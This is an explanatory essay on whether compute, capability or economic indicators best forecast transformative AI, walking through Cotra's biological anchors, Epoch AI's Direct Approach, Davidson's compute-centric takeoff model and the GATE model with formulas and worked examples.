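# Whether compute, capability or economic indicators best forecast transformative AI

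## What is being forecast, and what makes an indicator useful

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. No such system exists yet, and forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. Forecasters disagree partly about how AI works and partly about which indicators to watch: the computing power used to train models, the tasks models can do, the money and economic growth they produce, or the help they give researchers building the next ones.

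Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can help funders decide what to support. Ajeya Cotra wrote one of the best-known forecasts in 2020, as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that Open Philanthropy most needed to know whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, the organisation could bet on particular institutions and kinds of model. If arrival only became plausible 40 years out, slower work, such as programmes for high-school students, would make more sense.

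Transformative AI has never existed, so forecasters can't extend its past record the way they can extend the population curve to estimate when the world will reach ten billion people. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky pointed out that nobody can draw such a curve for "transformativeness", and proposed extending the curve of some underlying quantity instead. He compared this to watching a pan of water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F. It shows no bubbles, but it will boil if it reaches 212°F. Similarly, hospitals were quiet in January 2020, but some people foresaw the emergency from the growth in COVID-19 cases.

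Predicting when a pan of water will boil is easier than predicting when AI will become transformative, because we know water's boiling point. AI forecasters have plenty of measurements, but they have to guess what level would mean AI is transformative, and they disagree about what to measure.

### Rival definitions of the target

Cotra counts software as transformative if it would speed up economic growth tenfold, as the industrial revolution did. Growth in world output rose from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Transformative AI would raise growth to 20–30% a year, which she puts at roughly a doubling every two and a half years.

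Under her definition, growth has to accelerate only if people use the software everywhere it is profitable. This separates the technology from its adoption. If regulators kept such software out of hospitals, banks and factories, growth might stay at 3% and the software would still qualify, but nobody could confirm its arrival from the national accounts.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky describes one kind of AI that he thinks would be transformative. It would automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and it could be a single system or a collection of specialised ones. He calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. He reasons that the supply of human minds limits the pace of innovation and grows slowly, while software that does researchers' work can make copies of itself.

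Karnofsky presents PASTA as narrower than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive tasks people do. Forecasters differ on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. One of the milestones in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could transform the economy before reaching that level. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model might be somewhat less capable than a person overall, but far better at some things and with gaps in others.

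The AI Futures Project's main target, the Automated Coder, is much narrower. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is defined by roughly the same choice between the AI and the company's human researchers. Neither milestone requires any change in the wider economy.

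These events could fall years apart, even in one person's forecast. In December 2025 Eli Lifland put his median date for the Automated Coder at mid-2032. He gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, would follow within three years, leaving 40% for a longer gap or no superintelligence at all. In November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This was not a forecast of 25% economic growth that year.

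Survey forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 352 AI researchers in 2017. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was about 2061. A random subset of respondents were asked instead about the full automation of all occupations, and their median was about 2138. The median date for automating AI research was about 2104, which contradicts the 2061 figure, because AI research is one of the tasks that human workers do. A similar survey in 2023 produced medians of 2047 and 2116, again depending on the definition. Karnofsky concluded that the 2017 respondents were not thinking very hard about the questions, and that seems right. Their answers are poor evidence about AI, and the 77-year gap between 2061 and 2138 is a good reason to ignore any forecast year that comes without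 its definition.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four published definitions of transformative AI and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, for instance about what counts as a radical change to welfare, wealth or power.

### What forecasters watch

The indicators fall into four families. Some forecasters track inputs, chiefly compute and the spending that pays for it. They count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the world's available AI compute is tripling every year.

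Others track capabilities using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, or a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one score per model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the most closely watched capability measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

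Economic indicators, a third family, track the revenue of AI companies, the productivity of firms that use AI, and the growth of whole economies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $47 billion in May 2026.

The newest indicators measure how much AI speeds up AI research. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

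The four families of indicators measure different stages of one causal chain. Money buys compute, compute and research ideas produce capabilities, and capabilities bring in revenue and eventually economic growth. Capabilities also speed up research, which improves them further.

### A trend, a threshold and a link

A forecast based on any indicator combines a measured trend, a threshold, and an assumed link between crossing that threshold and the arrival of transformative AI.

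Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model can finish legal jobs that take a lawyer 4 hours, and that this length doubles every six months. A forecaster judges that a law firm could do without junior lawyers once a model can finish jobs of 64 hours. Going from 4 to 64 is a factor of 16, or four doublings, so the forecast is two years from now. The general formula is

T = D × log₂(X\* / X₀)

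where T is the waiting time, D the doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double), X₀ the present level and X\* the threshold.

This forecast can fail in several ways:

- The tests may flatter the model, so that it really manages only 2-hour jobs. That adds one doubling, and six months.
- The firm may really need 256-hour jobs. That adds two doublings, and the wait becomes three years.
- The doubling time may stretch to nine months, which also makes the wait three years.
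- The 64-hour mark may arrive on schedule while the junior lawyers keep their jobs, because much of their day goes on calming clients and chasing documents.

In the last case the link was wrong, and no correction to the other numbers would rescue the forecast.

Because the quantity grows exponentially, even a large mistake about the threshold may move the date only a little. Forecasters usually express such mistakes in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, each of which takes about 3.3 doublings. If the doubling time is six months, a threshold that is ten times too low makes the forecast about 20 months too early. If the doubling time is two years, the same mistake makes it more than six and a half years too early. People who disagree widely about the threshold can therefore give similar dates while growth is fast, but their dates will differ more if it slows.

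Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach a given level of capability with less computation, so a raw FLOP count understates progress. Forecasts built on compute therefore need a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen base year. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and its algorithms need a tenth of the compute that base-year algorithms needed for the same result, the effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. If training compute doubles every six months and the algorithmic gain doubles every twelve, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 2 = 8 in a year, which means it doubles every four months. Researchers can count training compute, but they have to infer the algorithmic gain from how well models perform, so any flaw in the performance tests carries over into effective compute.

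Published forecasts fit the same pattern. In Cotra's, the trend is the amount of compute a developer could afford, and the threshold is the amount needed to train a transformative model. The link is her assumption that transformative AI will arrive roughly when a developer can afford that much compute. She told Filan that a shortage of data or training environments could delay its arrival, and that a set of specialised models could bring it sooner.

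*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also includes a deliberately simple extrapolation of revenue. Leading AI companies had annual revenue of about $20 billion in late 2025, and it was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, in six years, at the end of 2031. The method assumes that revenue on this scale would mean AI is doing most of the world's work. The paper gives the method only some weight, because revenue trends change all the time and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

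Forecasts can also combine families of indicators. The AI Futures Project, for example, has used METR's time horizons, a measure of capability, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

### Four tests of an indicator

An indicator is useful to the extent that people can measure it well, its threshold is clear, its link to the event being forecast is stable, and it gives a readable signal early enough to act on.

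Every family of indicators is hard to measure. The best models have reached the top of METR's task set, and according to Wiblin, little more can be said than that they often complete tasks that take humans 12 to 24 hours. Coyle and Poquiz argue in *Making AI Count* (2025) that current economic statistics would probably struggle to capture AI's full effect, partly because official data poorly reflect changes in service quality and business processes. The speed-up of AI research is hard to measure because it happens inside companies that control what outsiders see. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's report on the speed-up.

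Economic growth does best on thresholds, because Cotra's definition includes a number. Time horizons do badly, and Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required time horizon from three years of human work to one, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Under simple exponential growth with the four-month doubling time he was then using, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier. His reason may have been sound, but it was a judgment about how good the model seemed, and another forecaster could look at the same model and leave the threshold unchanged.

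The stability of the link is the hardest thing to check, because forecasters can observe it only over the range that AI has already covered. AI has also progressed in an order that human development would not suggest. Computers beat the best human chess players in 1997, long before software could reliably tell photographs of dogs from cats. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research task that models can handle, and that the gap is widening. He bases this on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google. If he is right, METR's trend could continue and still mislead anyone who uses it to predict a date.

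Indicators that give earlier warning tend to do worse on the other tests. World economic growth measures Cotra's target almost directly, since the target is a rate of growth, but it cannot speed up until the software exists and firms are using it. Kokotajlo adds, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, that people may lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk years before growth picks up. Training compute rises well before transformative AI arrives, but forecasters have to guess how much of it will be enough.

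A low reading on an indicator can also be useful, because it gives some assurance that the event is not close. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that strong quantitative indicators no longer rule out transformative AI arriving soon. In the same passage, quoted by Wiblin, he says that arrival within one to four years is consistent with existing trends and that forecasters are "flying blind".

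## Forecasting from the compute that human-level AI would need

Forecasters can measure compute more reliably than the other indicators. They can estimate the FLOP in a training run from the type of chips used, their number and how long they ran, without judging the model's capability. Computing has also become cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades. AI Impacts, a research group that gathers data for AI forecasts, examined a table in which the price of a billion operations a second fell by 14 orders of magnitude in 54 years, or tenfold about every four years. The group considered the table dubious because many entries had no citation, but another AI Impacts page gives the same rate for the quarter-century to 2017.

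Forecasters can look at budgets as well as past trends, because companies plan data centres years ahead. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. At that pace, the largest models would cost over a billion dollars to train by 2027. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from the research group Epoch AI.

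Forecasters still need to estimate how much compute human-level AI would require, and most have looked to the human brain, the only system we know of that can do the full range of human cognitive work.

### Early estimates from the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that a computer would need about 10¹³ operations a second to match the brain. He compared the retina with computer-vision programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and personal computers by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a figure of about 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected human-level AI by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who also reasoned from the growth of computing, said in 2011 that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

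Estimates of the brain's computing power depend heavily on what the estimator counts. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* includes a calculation that multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses (connections) each and 200 firings a second, which gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. Its author suspects Kurzweil would admit that the calculation is tendentious. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses an average of 0.1 to 2 firings a second, at most a hundredth of the 200 assumed in that calculation.

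The early forecasts also left out training. They estimated when hardware could run a human-level AI, but a developer first has to train one, which takes far more compute than running it for a second. Supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure by 2002, but nobody had a human-level AI to run on them.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She set out six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors. (Later accounts differ on the number. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, counts five in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from 2026.)

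Three of the six concern ordinary neural networks, scaled up to about the power of a brain. Cotra puts the brain at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and assumes that a model would need ten times as much, to allow for cruder design. She counts this per subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. She estimates that such a network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. The compute needed to train it is

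Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

where F is FLOP per subjective second, H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The bracket gives the number of examples, and K and α are constants that describe how much more data a larger network needs.

Cotra's example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a network smaller than a mouse's brain that uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and has 3 × 10⁹ parameters. Each training example is an hour of play. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the network needs about 65 billion examples, and training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost around $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

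Cotra was most uncertain about H, which she calls the effective horizon length. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. (METR's time horizon instead measures the length of task that a finished model can do.) A model that learns to predict text gets feedback on every word, so its examples are very short. However, she argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Natural selection gave people that ability over many generations, each lasting months or years, and a developer might likewise need to watch a model for years of subjective time to tell whether it learns well.

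She also saw ways to shorten the examples. People can immediately reward behaviour whose benefits come later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Some skills may also carry over from short problems to long ones. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic on small numbers may be able to do it on large ones. To cover the range of possible lengths, she used short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

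The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F and an example length of years, but cuts the parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes, each of which grew into a large brain. Cotra was sceptical because current networks use vastly more parameters for the same amount of computation. She calculated that if this approach worked, the video-game model would have cost only a few million dollars to train, and somebody would probably have built it.

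The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra adjusted the figure upwards, first because machine learning is less efficient than a child's brain, and then because training runs near the low end of the range had not produced transformative AI. Her median was 10²⁸ FLOP.

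The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra gave the average ancestor the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. The same summary gives the weights she put on the anchors:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
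| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

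Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures are too low. Each median has a wide distribution around it, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that in the combined distribution, amounts from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP all have a non-negligible probability.

### When a developer could afford it

Three trends close the gap between the compute a developer can buy and the compute it needs. Developers spend more on their largest training runs, each dollar buys more FLOP, and better algorithms reduce the requirement. If all three are exponential, their rates add up, and the waiting time is

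T = log₂(R / (S × E)) / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + 1/d₃)

Here R is the compute requirement, S is the spending on the largest run and E is the FLOP per dollar, all in the starting year. d₁ and d₂ are the doubling times of spending and of FLOP per dollar, and d₃ is the requirement's halving time.

Cotra published a template in which readers can enter their own values. Its settings start in 2025 with a $1 billion training run and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so a developer can afford 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spending doubles every 2 years, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and the compute required halves every 2 years, so the gap between required and affordable compute shrinks by 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.4 doublings a year. For the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement starts at 75 million times what the developer can afford, a gap of about 26.2 doublings. Closing it takes 26.2 / 1.4, or nearly 19 years, so the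 required compute becomes affordable in late 2043.

The same calculation gives 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2052 for the long-horizon anchor and 2059 for the evolution anchor. The highest compute requirement is thirteen orders of magnitude above the lowest, but the dates are only 31 years apart.

Spending can't double forever, so the template limits it to 1% of the leading economy's output, which is assumed to grow 3% a year. If that economy is the United States, with an output of about $21 trillion in 2020, spending reaches the limit around 2042. The limit delays the medium-horizon crossing by only a few months, but it moves the evolution anchor's crossing from 2059 to 2067.

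Cotra ran the calculation over the whole distribution of requirements, which gives a probability for each year instead of one date. The model reached 50% in 2052, according to Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra summarized the model's result as a median of about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. Her alternative settings moved the median to 2040 in the aggressive version and 2090 in the conservative one, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

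Cotra acknowledged that she had researched algorithmic progress less than her other projections. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, a leading model from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could optimise directly for image classification but had no transformative model to test their improvements on. This assumption delayed the medium-horizon crossing only modestly, from about 2041 with a 16-month halving time to late 2043. Alexander reports that algorithms have improved faster than the 2020 paper found, by about threefold a year, which would bring the crossing forward to 2035.

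### A requirement without the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach derives a compute requirement from scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to the compute used to train it. Some of that error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest, called the excess error, measures how much the model's writing differs from a person's.

A judge who is trying to tell the two apart gains a little evidence from each token (a word or part of a word). For an ideal judge, the number of tokens needed is roughly

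N = ln(odds) / ε

where ε is the excess error per token and the odds are how sure the judge wants to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ε is 0.01 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so 460 tokens are enough, about a page of text. If the developer halves the excess error, the judge needs two pages.

The forecaster then picks a length that matters, such as that of a scientific paper, and uses the scaling law to find how much compute would reduce the excess error enough for that length. If the error halves each time compute grows a hundredfold, going from one page to a hundred takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute. This requirement is best treated as a rough upper bound, because a model could be very useful long before experts mistook its papers for those of a human expert.

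Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines this requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the supply and cost of compute. With default values based on historical trends, it gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. The method avoids guesses based on biology, but forecasters still have to choose the length of text, and the scaling law has to hold far beyond the models that researchers fitted it to. It also treats writing that looks like a scientist's as evidence that the model can do a scientist's work, even though some of that work is never written down.

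### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI risk, rejected the whole biological method in 2021. He argued that people keep making such estimates, which never work. He expected somebody to publish another one putting AGI 30 years away when it was two years away. He thought the compute that evolution or a brain used was very weak evidence about a machine that works differently. He also expected that, well before the 2050s, researchers would find a new approach to AI that bypassed the calculation.

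Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra does not make about how transformative AI will be developed. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the complaints he had heard about the method but still found it useful for setting limits on timelines. If a developer could this century afford even the amount of compute in the evolution anchor, a forecaster would need a reason to expect AI to take longer.

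The evolution anchor is an unreliable upper limit, though. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* notes that it counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. To repeat evolution, a developer would have to simulate an environment rich enough to reward intelligence, which would take far more computing resources than storing text or running a simple video game.

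Alexander reopened the argument in 2026 with a partial defence of Cotra. He thinks she was right that compute would drive progress and that researchers could measure the gains, and he sees no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected. The nearest candidate is test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation while it answers a question, but he considers it too small to count. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, because AI could come early in two ways and Cotra's calculation allowed for only one.

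Critics replied that test-time compute was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. They estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A defender of Cotra answered that the gains are limited, because heavy computation on each answer soon costs more than hiring a person. Cotra's formula includes only training compute, so a forecaster who used it would have missed this source of progress, whether or not it was a new paradigm.

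They also disagreed about the anchors. Alexander says that the extreme ones cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor (a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days) is kept. The critics thought that this made matters worse, because a second absurd figure in the opposite direction from the one based on nematodes is no reason to trust the average. They have a point about the method, but the medium-horizon anchor can be used without the extreme ones, and it gives a similar date.

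Alexander is less convincing when he argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor because models can already do tasks lasting seconds. Cotra's horizon describes the examples a model trains on. Her short-horizon hypothesis is that a model trained on short examples would become transformative at around 10³¹ FLOP, and nobody has trained a model with that much compute.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model merely restates Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. If prices fall indefinitely, a developer will eventually be able to afford any amount of compute, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that cheaper computing is only one background assumption, and that the model is useful because it turns that assumption into a date.

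By a rough calculation from Cotra's template settings, falling prices supply 0.4 of the 1.4 doublings a year at first, or less than a third. Once spending reaches its limit, they supply more than two-fifths. Without any fall in prices, the medium-horizon crossing moves from 2044 to about 2059, and the evolution anchor from 2067 to nearly 2100. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore strong against the later dates and fairly weak against the earlier ones. He also complained in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander now thinks this mattered more than Moore's law.

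Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, accepted Cotra's framework but criticised how she handled uncertainty. She gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used single fixed numbers for the halving times of compute prices and algorithms. He argued that these should have been distributions that change over time, and that fixing them made the model overconfident. The formula supports his argument, because if the requirement's halving time could be anywhere from one to three years, the medium-horizon crossing could come anywhere between 2039 and 2046, even with everything else fixed.

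Cotra's defenders can point out that her alternative settings and template let readers try other values. Alexander thinks these served as a sensitivity analysis only in spirit, because her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which adds the effect of AI on AI research, the estimate moved to 2030.

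Another defence is that Cotra's forecast has not failed yet, because she defined her target by its effect on economic growth, while Alexander compares her date with forecasts of AGI. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but her estimate of algorithmic progress would make the date too late under either definition.

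## Models that join compute to economic growth

In Cotra's calculation, spending, chip prices and algorithms follow their own trends until a developer can afford a transformative model, however useful earlier models are. But if software could do a fifth of the world's office work, companies would spend more on the next model, and researchers would use the current one to design better chips and algorithms. All three trends would speed up before anyone could afford a transformative model.

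Tom Davidson added these effects to Cotra's method in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy. His Full Takeoff Model can forecast when AGI will arrive, but he built it mainly to estimate how long takeoff will last. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from economically important to far beyond human ability. He measures it as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

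### The gap between 20% and 100%

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person does with their brain or could do remotely. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. The full version of his study, *Takeoff speeds report*, weights each task by the total pay that people earned while doing it in 2020. If people earned 1% of all pay while writing emails, writing emails would be 1% of tasks.

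AI can "readily" automate a task if there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it, and if firms could make the necessary changes within a year and would profit from them. Firms need not have automated the task yet. World output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point.

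His best guess is that AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ effective FLOP to train, counted in 2020 algorithms. AI able to perform 20% of them would take 10³². He calls the difference, four orders of magnitude, the effective FLOP gap, and he pieced it together from several kinds of evidence:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which makes the gap about five orders of magnitude.
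- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Stretched a long way, this gives 120 points for a brain ten times larger, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the compute, so the gap would be two orders.
- Short training examples may be enough for the first 20% of tasks, while the rest need examples that last months. The gap would then be more than five orders.
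- Firms find it awkward to automate part of a job. AI good enough to be worth the trouble may be nearly good enough to do the whole job, which would make the gap smaller.

This evidence is weak, and the estimates don't agree. Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Cotra extended past trends in FLOP per dollar and in the efficiency of algorithms, which Davidson calls software. He derives both from research spending instead, with a type of equation that economists use to describe how each discovery makes the next one harder. Epoch AI's later model uses the same type, and its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), writes it as

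growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is the level of the technology, I is the spending on research and θ is a constant. If φ is positive, progress slows as the technology improves, unless spending rises to compensate.

Davidson's fit to past data gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency for every doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. With λ set to 1, these correspond to a φ of 0.8 for software and 0.2 for hardware. Each time algorithms become twice as efficient, developers must spend about 74% more on research to keep progress at the same pace. Chip designers need to spend only about 15% more for each doubling of FLOP per dollar.

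The exponent λ sets the penalty for adding parallel researchers. Ten researchers working for ten years make more progress than a hundred working for one year. If λ were 0.7, ten times as many researchers would make progress five times as fast, and if it were 0.4, only two and a half times as fast. The penalty matters much more once developers can run AI researchers in huge numbers, because nearly all of the extra effort is then parallel.

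### What partial automation adds

When AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises for two reasons. People move to the remaining tasks and do more of each, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI also does far more of the automated tasks than people ever did. That helps until the tasks only people can do hold everything else back. With unlimited AI labour, the total gain is

1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

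where ρ is a negative number that describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. The further ρ is below zero, the tighter the bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. If ρ were −2, the most that automating half the tasks could do is multiply output by 2.8.

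The same formula describes research, with research work in place of output. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three linked production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each uses labour, equipment and effective compute as inputs.

### One year of the feedback loop

A simplified one-year example, calculated by hand from Davidson's growth rates, shows how the parts of the model connect. The year starts when AI can readily automate 20% of tasks, at 10³² effective FLOP. The largest training run is assumed to already use the largest possible share of the world's AI chips. Without help from AI, software would improve by 31% a year, FLOP per dollar would rise by 23% and spending on chips by 22%.

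1. AI does a fifth of the research tasks, which multiplies research input by between 1.25 and 1.95. Take 1.6.
2. Ignoring the penalty for parallel work, software and FLOP per dollar improve 1.6 times as fast, at about 50% and 37%.
3. AI also raises economic growth, say from 3% to 7%, so spending on training grows at 26% instead of 22%.
4. The three rates add up to 113%. Compounded continuously, that multiplies effective compute by about 3.1, or half an order of magnitude.
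5. If the share of tasks rises evenly from 20% at 10³² FLOP to 100% at 10³⁶, AI can now automate about 30% of tasks.
6. At 30%, AI multiplies research input by between 1.4 and 2.9, so the next year goes faster.

Without AI's help, effective compute would have grown 2.1-fold and the share of tasks would have reached about 27%. The difference is small in the first year but compounds.

### Results and what drives them

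Davidson first estimated how long takeoff would last if AI did nothing to speed it up. Effective compute grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap took eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully lengthened this to 12 years, and letting AI automate research and production cut it to five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

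Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gives with the same distribution of compute requirements. The model's online description gives 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. When Davidson used a distribution with a median five orders of magnitude lower, at 10³¹ FLOP, the date moved to 2034, a shift about as large as the one produced by his additions to Cotra's method.

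The compute requirement affected the length of takeoff more than any other input, followed by the size of the gap and the penalty for parallel research. The returns to software research and how much easier research is to automate than other work came next. The strength of the bottleneck from unautomated tasks ranked sixth, which is surprising given how much it changes the formula above. One reason may be that AI passes quickly through the range in which some tasks remain unautomated.

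If the requirement stays at 10³⁶, a wider gap means that AI can perform 20% of tasks sooner and has longer to speed up research, so takeoff lasts longer but AGI arrives earlier. A forecaster who expects useful AI long before AGI should therefore expect AGI sooner than a plain compute threshold implies.

The simulations also show how different indicators would change before full automation. Five years before it, the median doubling time is 2.7 years for FLOP per dollar and 2.4 years for software efficiency, both only slightly shorter than five years earlier. Two years before full automation, both have fallen to 1.2 years. World output is already growing about 8% a year five years before full automation, doubling every 8.4 years. However, the model includes no delay between building an AI and using it, and Davidson strongly suspects that its growth figures are too high, so in practice the economic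 signal could come much later.

### GATE and the decision to invest

Davidson assumed that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks (a footnote gives 3%), and that spending then rises at rates he chose by looking at wartime production and past growth in research budgets. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates the spending instead. In it, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

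GATE keeps Davidson's gap and turns it into a formula for the share of tasks that AI can automate:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T / C) / Δ)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks already automated, T is the effective compute needed for full automation, C is the compute behind the best current model and Δ is the gap in orders of magnitude. The formula applies once C is within Δ orders of magnitude of T. With invented values of 5% for f₀, 10³⁶ for T, 4 for Δ and 10³⁴ for C, AI can automate 52.5% of tasks.

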